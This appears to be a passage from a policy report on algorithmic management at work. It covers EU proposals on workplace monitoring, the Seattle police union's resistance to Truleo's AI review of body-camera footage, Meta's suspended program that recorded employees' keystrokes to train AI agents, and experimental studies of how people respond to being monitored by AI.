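A warehouse worker whose employer uses the same kind of software as a delivery app has none of the directive's protections. In its resolution of 17 December 2025, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law covering every worker and employer in the EU. Besides the duty to consult staff, Parliament wants employers to give workers written information about such systems and to keep decisions under effective human oversight, which must not be "merely a formalistic exercise". Its list of forbidden data is longer than the directive's in several places.

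| Data | Directive (platforms) | Parliament's request (all employers) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional or psychological state | Banned | Banned, as are neurological states and cognitive activity |
| Private conversations | Banned | Banned, unless a legal obligation or someone's vital interests require it |
| Data from outside working time | Banned | Banned, as are data from private spaces and unnecessary location tracking |
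| Predictions about union activity and other rights | Banned | Banned |
| Biometric data | Banned for identifying someone from a database | Banned |

Some of these bans can hardly remain as written. A complete ban on biometric data would rule out a fingerprint lock on a laboratory door. A ban on monitoring cognitive activity might rule out software that detects when a lorry driver is falling asleep, which the AI Act deliberately allows. The ban on data from private spaces leaves unclear what an employer may record about someone who works from home.

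In the same resolution, members also wrote that technology at work should be "meticulously overseen rather than restrained", and they asked the Commission to test the effects on competitiveness and small firms and to avoid overlap with existing law.

The Commission replied that it would propose a legislative act, subject to the outcome of its consultation with unions and employers. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* described the Commission's intentions as vague. The Commission plans to use the Quality Jobs Act. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists automated management as one of five subjects, alongside health and safety, subcontracting, support for workers through digital and green change, and enforcement. The Commission wants to make automated decisions more transparent and to protect employees from "excessive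 monitoring", a much softer phrase than the Parliament's list of bans.

Unions want binding rules soon. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said in July that the Commission had picked the right issues but was still considering non-legislative options, which in ETUC's experience do not work. Aloisi and De Stefano want to go beyond consultation, with collective bargaining over whether and how employers introduce such systems and a duty to suspend harmful ones. Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) reports that Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, fears that the political climate will weaken the rules.

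Of the 34 organisations that answered the first consultation, 22 represented employers. Employers' associations have mostly argued that the GDPR, the AI Act and existing consultation rights already cover the subject, as Bitkom did in Germany in 2023. SGI Europe, which represents providers of public services such as hospitals, transport and energy, notes in its *First phase consultation of social partners under Article 154 TFEU* (2026) that its members often work under public-service obligations and within public budgets.

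The employers' objection about overlap is fair, at least for firms that use AI to evaluate staff. But if a warehouse scores its workers with software that uses no AI, neither the GDPR nor the AI Act would give them the right to know how much each indicator counts towards their score, or protect the person who overrides it. A short law could add that right and that protection without repeating the existing rules.

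Consultation also probably does employers little harm. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains from the new technology. But three firms in a country with strong works councils are weak evidence for the whole EU.

By the end of November 2026 the Commission had still not published the proposal. It had not confirmed whether there would be one directive or several, according to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*. Pape (2026), in *Towards a quality jobs act*, was unsure whether all five subjects would lead to new measures. The platform directive took five years from the Commission's proposal in December 2021 to the deadline for national laws. At that pace, rules for all workers would be due at the end of 2031.

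## Seattle's police union and the AI review of body-camera footage

Some police officers have also resisted software that monitors them at work. Unlike couriers and warehouse workers, who have little power over anyone else, police officers can stop, search and arrest people. In February 2023 the Seattle Police Department stopped using an AI tool that analysed its officers' body-camera recordings, after the president of their union accused it of spying on them.

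### Why departments wanted the software

The tool came from Truleo, a Chicago company. Its software transcribes the audio of each recording and searches the transcript for particular words and patterns, but does not analyse the video. It gives each encounter a professionalism score, according to Open Vallejo, a local newsroom in California. Officers who stay polite, give clear directions and explain their decisions tend to score well. Supervisors choose what the software flags, such as profanity, uses of force or a muted camera, and watch the flagged footage.

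Police departments review very little of their body-camera footage. Most American forces bought the cameras after a police officer killed Michael Brown, a Black teenager, in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. Axon, the largest supplier, stores more than 100 petabytes of footage, enough for over 5,000 years of high-definition video, according to ProPublica. Anthony Tassone, the chief executive of Truleo, says many departments review less than 1 per cent of what they record. His company sells AI software that reviews footage, but one of its customers, the chief of a 14-officer department in Pennsylvania, gave a similar figure in MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024). He said his department's mandatory spot checks covered about 1 per cent.

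Departments under outside supervision have another reason to want such a tool. In Aurora, Colorado, the police had to reform under a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement, and city attorneys told the council that Truleo would help the department comply faster. Seattle's police were also making reforms under a settlement with the US Department of Justice.

### What happened in Seattle

Seattle began using Truleo in 2021 and found the trial promising. The table gives the main dates in 2023, from Open Vallejo (2023) and Carter's *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny*.

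| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January | The department renews its contract for two years, at $400,000 |
| 23 January | A police car kills Jaahnavi Kandula, and a body camera records a union official joking about her death |
| 30 January | The news site Axios mentions that Seattle uses Truleo |
| 3 February | The news site GeekWire publishes an article about Seattle's use of it |
| 7 February | The department cancels the contract |
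| 2 August | A police department lawyer contacts the city's Office of Police Accountability about the recording |
| September | The recording becomes public and causes an international outcry |

Kandula, a 23-year-old graduate student, was crossing a street when an officer driving to an overdose call hit her. Moments earlier he had been driving at 74 miles per hour in a 25 mph zone. The department sent Daniel Auderer to check whether the driver was intoxicated. Auderer was also vice-president of the Seattle Police Officers Guild, the officers' union, and afterwards he phoned its president, Mike Solan. Auderer's body camera recorded only his side of the call. He laughed, suggested that the city write a cheque for $11,000 and said, "She had limited value." He later said he had been mocking the lawyers who would negotiate a settlement.

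Solan's public complaint was about Truleo. In Axios' *Seattle police union accuses department of "spying" on officers* (2023), he said the department had used the software since 2021 without telling officers and should have negotiated this change in working conditions with the union. He repeated the accusation a year and a half later in NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024), but added that he did not oppose Truleo itself and wanted the contract to settle how the department used it.

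### What is known about the motive

The union's objection clearly contributed to the cancellation. At first the department cited only reactions to the press articles as the reason for its decision, according to Axios' *Seattle police stop using AI system to analyze bodycam footage* (2023). In September it also cited a labour complaint by the guild and the city council's apparent lack of interest. The council had refused to fund the programme, so the department had paid for it from a discretionary fund. Solan told a radio host that the department ended the contract on the day he complained to the police chief.

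There is only indirect evidence that the union's leaders wanted to keep the recording from coming out. The software puts a "risk" label on recordings that contain certain words, including "dead", and Auderer says on the recording that Kandula was dead. Joel Merkel, a co-chair of the city's Community Police Commission, called the timing suspicious, particularly since the department had just renewed the contract. But nobody has produced a message or a witness connecting the complaint to the recording, and Solan had an ordinary reason to be angry that week, because he had just learned of the software from the press.

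It is also unclear whether Auderer was aware of the recording. He told investigators he was not, while Carter reports that a clip appears to show him noticing the camera at the end of the call and switching it off. Accounts also differ on how the recording came to light. MIT Technology Review reported that Truleo flagged it, but the department said an employee came across it during routine work, which Carter describes as going through audio for the investigation into the collision.

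If the department's account is right, the recording came to light because someone had died and an employee had to listen to the audio. A similar remark after an ordinary traffic stop would probably have gone unnoticed, since almost nobody reviews that footage.

### Vallejo and the vendor's explanation

The police department in Vallejo, California, had dropped Truleo shortly before. Its chief, Shawny Williams, hired the company in 2021 as part of his reforms. Officers passed a vote of no confidence in him, and in January 2022 the union's lawyers sent him a grievance and a demand to stop using the software because he had introduced it unilaterally. Williams offered to meet the union, but it kept opposing the tool.

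By the end of October 2022 the software had flagged "risk events" that supervisors had not reviewed, and a Truleo representative emailed a reminder to the deputy chief, Jason Ta. Less than a week later Ta became interim chief, and about a month after that he cancelled the contract. A Truleo employee later told a civil rights lawyer, in messages from the company's Twitter account, that Ta cancelled because the software was starting to reveal unprofessional behaviour. This claim comes from a supplier that had just lost a customer, although Ta had told the company in May that the union was "not fond of the idea". The union's president, Michael Nichelini, told MIT Technology Review that he was not against transparency. He thought the tool was meant for discipline, and that the department should deal with poor pay and understaffing instead of buying software.

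Tassone said that Vallejo and Seattle were the only departments ever to cancel and that, unlike the others, they had not met with their unions to explain the benefits. This explanation is plausible and fits Solan's complaint. But Tassone offered no evidence of what the other departments had discussed with their unions, and his explanation puts the blame on the customers. The Vallejo union had also tried to stop the appointment of an interim police auditor, again arguing that the city had not consulted it properly, so an earlier conversation about Truleo might not have changed much.

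Talking to the union can also make it harder to publish the findings. Tassone told ProPublica that most of his customers were unwilling to publish what the software found because of pressure from police unions and their own management.

### The people on the other side of the camera

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington objected to Truleo on behalf of the public. Body cameras record many people who aren't suspected of a crime, and software that makes those recordings searchable could also help the police with surveillance. The ACLU of Colorado opposed the tool in Aurora for similar reasons, as Denver7's *ACLU Colorado opposes AI review of Aurora PD body camera video* reports.

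Tassone replied that Truleo separates officers' voices from those of civilians and analyses what the officers say. According to Truleo's website, the software can also remove details that identify civilians. These safeguards are useful, but a department used to having all its footage transcribed could still buy a different program or change the settings. Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part Two* therefore recommends rules that forbid police to use accountability tools for surveillance. In the EU, purpose limitation would already restrict such a change.

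The ACLU of Washington welcomed the cancellation in February 2023 but called it troubling in September, after the recording of Auderer came out. The two reactions are consistent because the group wanted both privacy for civilians and oversight of the police, and cancelling the contract achieved only privacy.

### Whether AI review changes how officers behave

Truleo's own case study of Alameda, California, reported 36 per cent fewer uses of force after the police there adopted the software. Independent researchers have since run two controlled studies, with mixed results.

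Ian Adams of the University of South Carolina led a six-month study of 220 Aurora police officers and, according to Stirm Group's press release *Study*, 180 deputies in Richland County, South Carolina. Both agencies had control groups. In Aurora, incidents of profanity, insults, threats and inappropriate language fell by 57 per cent between July and December 2023, according to Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. Richland had no such fall, but "highly professional" behaviour nearly doubled among deputies who were monitored and could see how the software rated them. The study appeared in *Criminology* in 2026, according to the notes for The Jeff-alytics Podcast.

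The other study was a trial in Arizona, led by Michael White and Aili Malm of Arizona State University and described in Arnold Ventures' *A process and outcome evaluation of automated body worn camera review technology*. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports the published results, which cover the police in Apache Junction and Casa Grande. The researchers randomly assigned officers to work with or without Truleo for six months. Officers with Truleo got more high professionalism ratings, but the difference could have been chance. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses of the two departments combined, but those results weakened after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

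The professionalism ratings need particular caution because the software produces them. Adams told NHPR that officers earn points for using more than 25 words to explain something, and that some admitted to playing by the software's rules. A driver may still benefit when an officer explains a stop only to raise a score. But a higher score is weak evidence that officers treat people better in ways the formula does not count, so a clearer Arizona result on force would have been more useful.

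Aurora also stopped using the tool despite good results. It let its one-year, $250,000 contract lapse in March 2024, some months before the researchers' findings came out, so Tassone's statement that only two departments had left is out of date.

### What Seattle's contract now provides

In November 2023 Seattle's council set aside $250,000 for the police to use Truleo, but by September 2024 the department had not gone back to the company. The union has since signed a new contract that runs to the end of 2027 (City of Seattle, *Agreement*). The council approved it six to three (Sundberg, 2025, *Seattle Approves Controversial Police Guild Contract, Three Councilmembers Dissent*).

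Article 15.1 lets the city introduce new and automated equipment, provided that this does not alter a specific benefit elsewhere in the contract without the guild's agreement. Before the city sets or revises performance standards, it must put them to a joint committee and give the guild time to study them. If supervisors used a professionalism score to rate officers, the score would arguably count as such a standard. The guild would then hear about the score in advance, which did not happen in 2021, but could not veto it under this article.

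State law also requires the city to bargain over many working conditions, but in Article 20 the two sides gave up the right to demand further bargaining during the contract, except where the contract says otherwise. One exception covers changes in working conditions that result from the city's 2017 police accountability ordinance. On this reading, the guild could probably insist on bargaining over AI review introduced under the ordinance, but might not be able to if the department simply bought it as equipment, though the guild would no doubt dispute that.

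The appendix on body-worn video covers how recordings count as evidence and lets officers watch their own footage except in investigations of the most serious uses of force. If an officer's statement in such a case conflicts with the video, the city may not discipline the officer for the discrepancy unless it proves an intent to deceive. An AI tool that compared statements with footage could find many such discrepancies, but few would lead to discipline.

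### Workers who hold power over others

Tassone dismisses officers' privacy complaints. He says his Wall Street employers monitored all his emails for 20 years, and that the public would never accept less for people with "guns and badges". He has a point, because the case for monitoring is much stronger for police officers than for Amazon workers, though it intrudes on both. A scanner left idle for ten minutes mostly concerns Amazon, while an officer's threat concerns a driver who cannot easily walk away and may not be believed afterwards.

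That does not justify monitoring officers in secret. Telling them about the software does the public no harm and may well make it work better, since the Richland deputies who improved could see their ratings. Officers can also switch a camera off or "forget" to switch it on, as MIT Technology Review points out, so a department that ignores its officers may end up with less footage to analyse.

Negotiation is harder to defend because the people whom officers stop take no part in it. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy's *Police Collective Bargaining and Police Violence* (2024) describes how police unions have used contracts and legislation to prevent community oversight, restrict investigations and erase disciplinary records. Philadelphia police policy bars supervisors from disciplining officers based on spot checks of video. Hans Menos, former head of the city's civilian oversight body,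 says the police union pushed for this rule, which he considers worse than not requiring supervisors to use the footage at all.

Unions and managers can also agree too easily. A police chief may be as reluctant as the union to see bad footage made public, and a contract that keeps the findings confidential suits them both. Any scheme that relies on employers and workers to settle monitoring between themselves has this weakness when the monitoring is supposed to protect someone else. Airlines' agreements with pilots' unions on flight data carry the same risk, although pilots share their passengers' interest in landing safely.

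In *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, Heydari, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) want elected bodies to authorise such tools, with independent testing and public input. They argue that the footage belongs to the public and should be open to researchers and oversight bodies as well as the police. Outside researchers have already analysed footage from New York, using AI models that were about 72 to 91 per cent accurate at distinguishing stops that legally require reasonable suspicion from lower-level encounters, according to University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities*. That is accurate enough for choosing which recordings a person should watch, but not for disciplining anyone.

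A city could bargain with the union over how supervisors use routine scores for coaching, and decide by law who outside the department must hear about a threat or an unreported use of force. In Seattle a new law might not be enough, because the city's current contract with the guild prevails wherever it conflicts with the accountability ordinance.

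## Meta's recording of employees' keystrokes and screens

In April 2026, Meta began recording how US office staff used their computers. Unlike the Seattle police officers who objected to Truleo, these workers had no union or labour contract. They protested with leaflets and a petition, and Meta made some concessions. It suspended the recording in June, after an employee found that anyone at the company could read some of the data.

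### What the software recorded

Meta called the programme the Model Capability Initiative, or MCI. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a research scientist announced it on 21 April to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit that builds the company's AI models. Its software ran on the work computers of US-based employees, where it recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites and took occasional screenshots.

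Meta wanted the recordings to train AI agents. Its models were good at research and coding but struggled to choose from dropdown menus or use keyboard shortcuts, so they needed real examples of people doing these things. Such examples are scarce. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes Alexandr Wang, who now leads Superintelligence Labs, as saying in 2024 that no pool of really valuable data for agents existed. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said the company would use the recordings only to train models, not to assess performance.

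If Meta kept that promise, MCI did not meet the Joint Research Centre's definition of digital monitoring, because Meta was not collecting the data to manage the employees it recorded. But an employer that wanted to check on its staff would record much the same data, and employees had only Meta's word that it would not use the data for that.

The day before the announcement, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, gave employees another reason to worry. In a memo, he described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct, review and improve them. The agents would automatically detect where someone had felt the need to step in and do better next time, so employees' corrections would help make further corrections unnecessary. That is a sensible way to improve an agent, but in the same week Meta confirmed that it would lay off 10 per cent of its staff, about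 8,000 people, and leave another 6,000 positions unfilled.

### From no opt-out to a 30-minute pause

When an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that nobody could on a work laptop. Gmail was among the approved sites, and he advised anyone with concerns not to check personal email on a work computer.

*Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that employees put up leaflets in at least five US offices on 12 May, eight days before the layoffs began. Staff found them in meeting rooms, on vending machines and in the toilets. In the leaflets, the employees called the tracking software an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and asked people to sign an online petition.

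The *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* demanded that the company stop collecting computer-use data from employees, contractors and interns to train AI. It argued that the software would inevitably pick up social security numbers and health information, and warned of breaches and unauthorised disclosure. The signatories could point to the €91 million fine that Ireland's data regulator imposed on Meta in 2024 for storing users' passwords in plain text, and to a March 2026 incident in which an employee exposed sensitive user data by following an AI agent's wrong instructions. They also complained that only executives could opt out.

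Other employees resisted without signing anything. heise's *After protests* reports that some repeatedly ignored the consent prompt that the software required, and others found ways to disable it in their device settings. The prompt is odd, since Bosworth had told staff they could not refuse.

The programme was also bigger than staff had understood. In late May, Reuters journalists Paul and Sterling reported that MCI was collecting data from more than 200 apps and websites. It could capture the contents of emails, chat messages, browsing history, clipboard actions and code changes, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*. Employees also complained because the software drained laptop batteries and used up home internet data.

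Meta made its concessions in a memo at the start of June, when the petition had more than 1,500 signatures. Stephane Kasriel, a vice-president in Superintelligence Labs, told staff that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes before it resumed automatically. They could apply for an exemption if they handled sensitive content, had limited bandwidth at home or worked in the field with little access to power. Meta also promised to summarise activity instead of recording the exact words people typed.

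Kasriel added that Meta remained confident in the privacy protections it had put in place at launch. The organisers were not satisfied and demanded that the company scrap MCI "entirely, immediately, forever".

### The data that everyone could read

Just over two weeks later, on 18 June, Meta discovered that employees across the company could open databases of MCI data, after an employee reported the problem through the internal system for security incidents. Kasriel said that Meta had dealt with it within four hours, but the first fix did not hold (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*). On Monday 22 June the company suspended the programme, but it could not stop the software everywhere at once, and some computers were still recording that afternoon.

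Internal documents listed the exposed records as full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, and "people & performance data". Employees also feared that the exposed data included their tax and medical records, which many had opened on their work computers, but nobody has confirmed this. Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 0 is the most serious, according to Quartz (2026). Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

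In an interview recorded in late June, Bosworth said that a researcher working with the data had put them in the wrong place, that no outsider had broken in, and that Meta did not suspect foul play, according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. His account is probably more reassuring about hackers than about monitoring, because one researcher's mistake had been enough to undo the protection.

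The table sets four of Meta's assurances to its staff beside what they learned later.

| What Meta told staff | What they learned later |
|---|---|
| The project had completed a privacy review | Bosworth admitted that the programme had fallen short of the standards in that review |
| The software ran on US employees' computers | It also captured messages from colleagues abroad |
| Only a few engineers could see the raw data | Anyone at Meta could read some of the data in processed form |
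| Meta would use the data only to train models | Meta has not explained how it used them, and no evidence of another use has appeared |

Bosworth said that the exposed data were in a "transformed" state, so Meta may have kept its carefully worded promise about the raw recordings while still leaving private conversations open to the whole company.

The leak also weakened Meta's promise not to use the data in performance reviews, though nobody has shown that Meta broke it. The promise relied on managers being unable to see the data, or at least choosing not to look. Once anyone could open the databases, managers could have read their own employees' private messages without Meta deciding to use them in reviews. One employee wrote that there was no sign of malicious access, but that it was "super frustrating" to find the data had not been locked down as promised.

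Many German agreements let a works council inspect stored data. Meta's US employees had no works council that could do this, and they learned of the failure because a colleague happened to find it.

### How much the protest achieved

The protest very probably led to the June concessions. Kasriel told staff in a memo that Meta had heard their concerns about personal data, battery life and control over recording, and each change addressed one of those concerns. Bosworth later gave a different explanation, saying that Meta had widened the opt-outs a couple of weeks after launch because it had been collecting too much of the same kind of data when its models needed variety.

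Bosworth's account fits the dates poorly, since the memo came six weeks after launch. He also called the new option an "infinite pause", while the memo allowed 30 minutes at a time, though perhaps employees could press the button again whenever the recording resumed. The memo is better evidence of Meta's reasons because Kasriel wrote it when the company made the change. But a manager writing to angry staff has a motive to tell them they were heard, and Bosworth's reason may have played some part.

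If Bosworth is right about variety, Meta had less need to record nearly all its US staff. A few hundred volunteers in different jobs might have supplied more useful examples than tens of thousands of people repeating the same tasks, such as opening a calendar. Meta could reply that volunteers are seldom typical and that rare tasks only turn up if many people take part, but this is hard to reconcile with Bosworth's own account that the programme was mostly collecting repeats.

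Meta gave the exposed data as its reason for the suspension, and Kasriel made a restart conditional on confidence in the data protection controls, without mentioning the petition. Three weeks earlier, Meta had kept the programme going even though the petition had more than 1,500 signatures. Without the leak, the programme would most likely have continued, with pauses.

The recording's failure to resume soon is harder to explain, since fixing access to a database does not normally take months. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported in mid-September that MCI was still off, by which time the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. Meta said the programme was suspended rather than cancelled, and indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. No outlet appears to have reported a restart by early December 2026.

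The protest may have mattered more at this stage than it did in June. Bosworth had told staff that morale was "probably one of the worst it's ever been" in the company's history, and restarting a hated programme after a leak was unlikely to improve it. Meta may also have decided that the data were not worth the trouble. Outsiders cannot tell which reason weighed more, but a management that wanted to avoid a second protest would be expected to make compulsory recording optional.

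The 1,800 signers were a little over 2 per cent of the 78,865 employees Meta had before the layoffs, though the share among US staff was probably higher. The layoffs presumably gave people a reason to object to training their possible replacements, but also a reason not to put their names on a public list. Engineers' threats to quit carry less weight when the employer is already cutting thousands of jobs.

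### What US law gave the staff

The leaflets and the petition cited the National Labor Relations Act, the 1935 law on union organising and collective bargaining. It protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve their working conditions, even if they have no union, so Meta could not lawfully punish staff other than supervisors for handing out leaflets about MCI. But the Act does not prohibit recording keystrokes, and because the employees had no recognised union to bargain for them, Meta was free to ignore their protest.

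Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that federal law sets no limit on worker surveillance and that state laws require at most that employers inform workers in broad terms. California goes somewhat further, as the petition pointed out, because its privacy laws let employees find out what data an employer holds on them, ask the employer to correct or delete it, and limit how the employer uses it. These are individual rights, and a deletion request would do little for someone whose keystrokes had already been used to train a model. The rights could still be useful for recordings that Meta has kept but not yet used.

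### Why Meta left Europe out

Meta did not install the software on its European employees' computers. Platformer attributes this to European privacy law and worker protections. Meta did not provide that explanation, but the law makes it plausible. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, told Reuters that MCI would probably violate the GDPR. He said that Italy expressly forbids using electronic monitoring to track productivity, and that German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime.

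In Europe, Meta would have run into most of the obstacles that earlier sections describe. It could not have relied on consent. To rely on its legitimate interests, it would have had to show that recording every keystroke was necessary, and Bosworth's remark about variety would have made that harder. A German works council could have vetoed the software whatever Meta promised about appraisals. These rules kept the programme off European employees' machines, while their American colleagues spent two months trying to get rid of it.

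The software could still capture a European employee's messages, such as when someone in Dublin wrote to a colleague in California whose computer was running it. Engadget's *Meta's employee mouse tracking program could reportedly violate EU privacy laws* reports that Meta said it had told staff outside the US that the tool was running on the computers of colleagues they might email or chat with. A legal expert told Reuters that even this limited capture could breach the GDPR. Notifying employees would not by itself give Meta the lawful basis it needs, and someone in Dublin could hardly avoid the recording except by not messaging colleagues in California.

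### The union drive in Britain

In May, some Meta employees in the United Kingdom began recruiting for United Tech and Allied Workers, a branch of the Communication Workers Union. They named their website Leanin.uk, after the book by Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's former chief operating officer. The drive was about more than MCI, which did not run on British computers. Eleanor Payne, an organiser with the union, cited job cuts, "draconian surveillance" and staff having to train the systems meant to replace them, according to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster.

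One of the London employees behind the union drive told Bansal that colleagues used to consider the risk of layoffs a fair trade for high pay, but that invasive monitoring and disrespect had changed their minds. The employee had changed their display name on Meta's internal platforms to "Union Rep" and believed the union needed 500 members to win recognition. By mid-June, a few weeks into the campaign, the employee said the union had a good number of sign-ups and hoped to grow from hundreds to thousands.

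Recognition would give the union a right to bargain for staff in Britain, but no say over software on laptops in California. If Meta brought MCI back, the union could at least press the company to keep British employees' messages out of it.

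## Experiments on how people respond to being monitored

The protest at Meta showed that many employees resent having their work recorded, but not how recording changes the way people work. Researchers can test this by monitoring some people and not others, or by varying who watches and why. Most of these experiments are short and involve students or online workers with little money at stake. Two recent studies are more useful because one took place in a real labour market and the other inside a company. Both are about employers who monitor how people use AI.

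### Small average effects

Employers usually justify monitoring by saying that it improves performance. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 233 results from 70 samples and found a correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and performance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Monitored employees were slightly less satisfied with their jobs (−0.10), slightly more stressed (0.11) and slightly more likely to misbehave at work (0.09). A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in stress between people.

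An early draft of another meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), found that workers have better attitudes where employers monitor more openly and less invasively. The published version also found no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

An average effect near zero can hide positive and negative effects that cancel out. In two call-centre studies, *The Invisible Eye?* links more frequent electronic assessment to better performance, including higher call-quality scores. Call centres suit monitoring because the work is repetitive and a recording captures most of it. But employees may have learned what the assessors listen for, which would raise their scores whether or not callers got better service. *Watched but not seen* (2025) calls the evidence on performance "mixed at best", which seems right.

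### Watched by a machine or by a person

In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) ran four experiments, with 1,195 people in total, on whether people mind being monitored by a machine more than by a human supervisor.

In one experiment, 157 students met on Zoom and thought up themes for a theme park in small groups. The researchers told some groups that an AI was following their work and others that a research assistant was. The "AI" was really a Zoom account named "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group was told that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone listing attractions for the park.

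Students who believed an AI was watching listed 6.1 attractions on average, compared with 8.4 for the others. The gap is about half a standard deviation, which psychologists would call medium-sized. When the researchers asked for feedback on the study, 31 per cent of the AI group criticised the monitoring, as did 7 per cent of the other group.

The comparison was not quite fair, because the assistant spoke to the students in person while the AI sent a written message. Schlund and Zitek therefore repeated the experiment with 117 people, using the same kind of written message and silent Zoom account for both. The gap shrank (6.2 attractions against 7.7). This time 12 per cent of the AI group criticised the monitoring, and nobody in the other group did.

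Neither version included an unmonitored group, so the results show that people did worse under an AI monitor than under a human one, but not whether either kind of monitoring made them do worse than no monitoring.

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures each. Half knew that ChatGPT would grade their captions, and half knew that a graduate student would. Each caption in the top 30 per cent for its picture earned a dollar. Workers competed only with others who had the same kind of grader, so their chances of earning the dollar did not depend on whether ChatGPT was strict or lenient.

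The workers with an AI grader wrote longer captions (251 characters against 229) in slightly less time. Almog and colleagues conclude that quality was lower for a given length, by 12 to 21 per cent of a standard deviation. Human graders gave the AI group slightly higher marks overall (5.07 against 4.97 out of 9) because they liked longer captions. Their marks for the AI group were lower only after adjusting for length, which the AI grader had changed. ChatGPT gave the group lower marks even without that adjustment.

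The other experiment is the clearest counterexample to the idea that workers resist machines. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 people did production tasks in the video game Minecraft under a human manager, an AI manager or a mixture of the two. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40 per cent. Workers' motivation and sense of fairness did not suffer, apparently because a bad rating from a machine upset them less than one from a person.

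Dong and colleagues warn that this could allow "silent exploitation", because people's anger helps keep human managers from underpaying them. If the warning is right, an employer cannot take the absence of complaints about an automated system as evidence that it treats people well.

### Why people respond as they do

Schlund and Zitek attribute this to a loss of autonomy. People tend to think an algorithm cannot take context into account, so they restrict their behaviour to avoid being misunderstood. One student whose exams were monitored by software described trying to sit as still as a mannequin. In a further experiment, 107 people recalled one occasion when an AI had monitored them and another when a person had. They remembered feeling less autonomy and a stronger wish to resist when the AI monitored them, and the difference in autonomy accounted for about half of the difference in the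 wish to resist.

The evidence on what people actually did is weaker. In the second theme-park experiment, feeling less autonomous had no detectable relationship to the number of ideas people produced. Schlund and Zitek suggest that the AI may have made it harder to concentrate, in which case the lower output was not resistance. People who felt less autonomous criticised the monitoring more. But only seven people criticised it, all in the AI group, so the statistical model could not estimate how much of the gap between the groups autonomy explained.

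For *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that monitored ones were more likely to ignore instructions, take unapproved breaks and steal office equipment. This could simply mean that employers monitor staff who misbehave, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They told half of another 200 employees that they were under electronic surveillance, then gave all 200 a series of tasks and a chance to cheat. The monitored half cheated more, though the article does not include the cheating rates.

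Monitored participants were also more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. Thiel and colleagues conclude that monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility for what they do. Another possibility is that people who had cheated were looking for someone to blame, since it is hard to tell from a questionnaire whether they cheated because they felt less responsible or only said so afterwards as an excuse.

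A third explanation, proposed in the field experiment *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, is that workers retaliate against an employer for distrusting them. In the experiment, monitoring improved the quality of work only when the incentives were harsh, but it made workers less punctual regardless of the incentives. About 10 per cent of participants stole, with or without monitoring. Retaliation fits the lateness, but one might also have expected it to increase theft.

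Thiel's result is hard to reconcile with an older field experiment at an American telemarketing company. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes how 768 employees phoned people to ask for donations to a nonprofit and earned bonuses for exceeding a target. Managers called some of the donors back and deducted unconfirmed pledges from the bonus totals. For the experiment, the company told employees about only some of the bad calls it found, so that monitoring seemed laxer than it was. Some employees then cheated more, as one would expect if monitoring deters cheating, while others did not change their behaviour.

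The results probably differ because a telemarketer who invented a pledge could lose money, whereas Thiel and colleagues mention no penalty for cheating in their experiment. They accept that monitoring deters specific offences, such as theft by restaurant staff, when punishment follows. Their result may apply mainly where employers monitor everything and seldom act on what they see, as with a good deal of office monitoring software.

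None of these experiments tested autonomy, responsibility and retaliation as competing explanations. Fairness has perhaps the best evidence, because Thiel and colleagues changed it directly by varying how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants received the cash they had been promised. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated cheated less. This also fits the retaliation explanation, since people have less reason to punish an employer who treats them well.

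### Monitoring how people use AI

For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on the online labour platform Upwork to sort 50 blurred pictures into categories such as "bear" or "truck". After giving a first answer for each picture, workers saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time, and could keep their answer or switch. A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and the scores influenced who would get a second job at double the pay.

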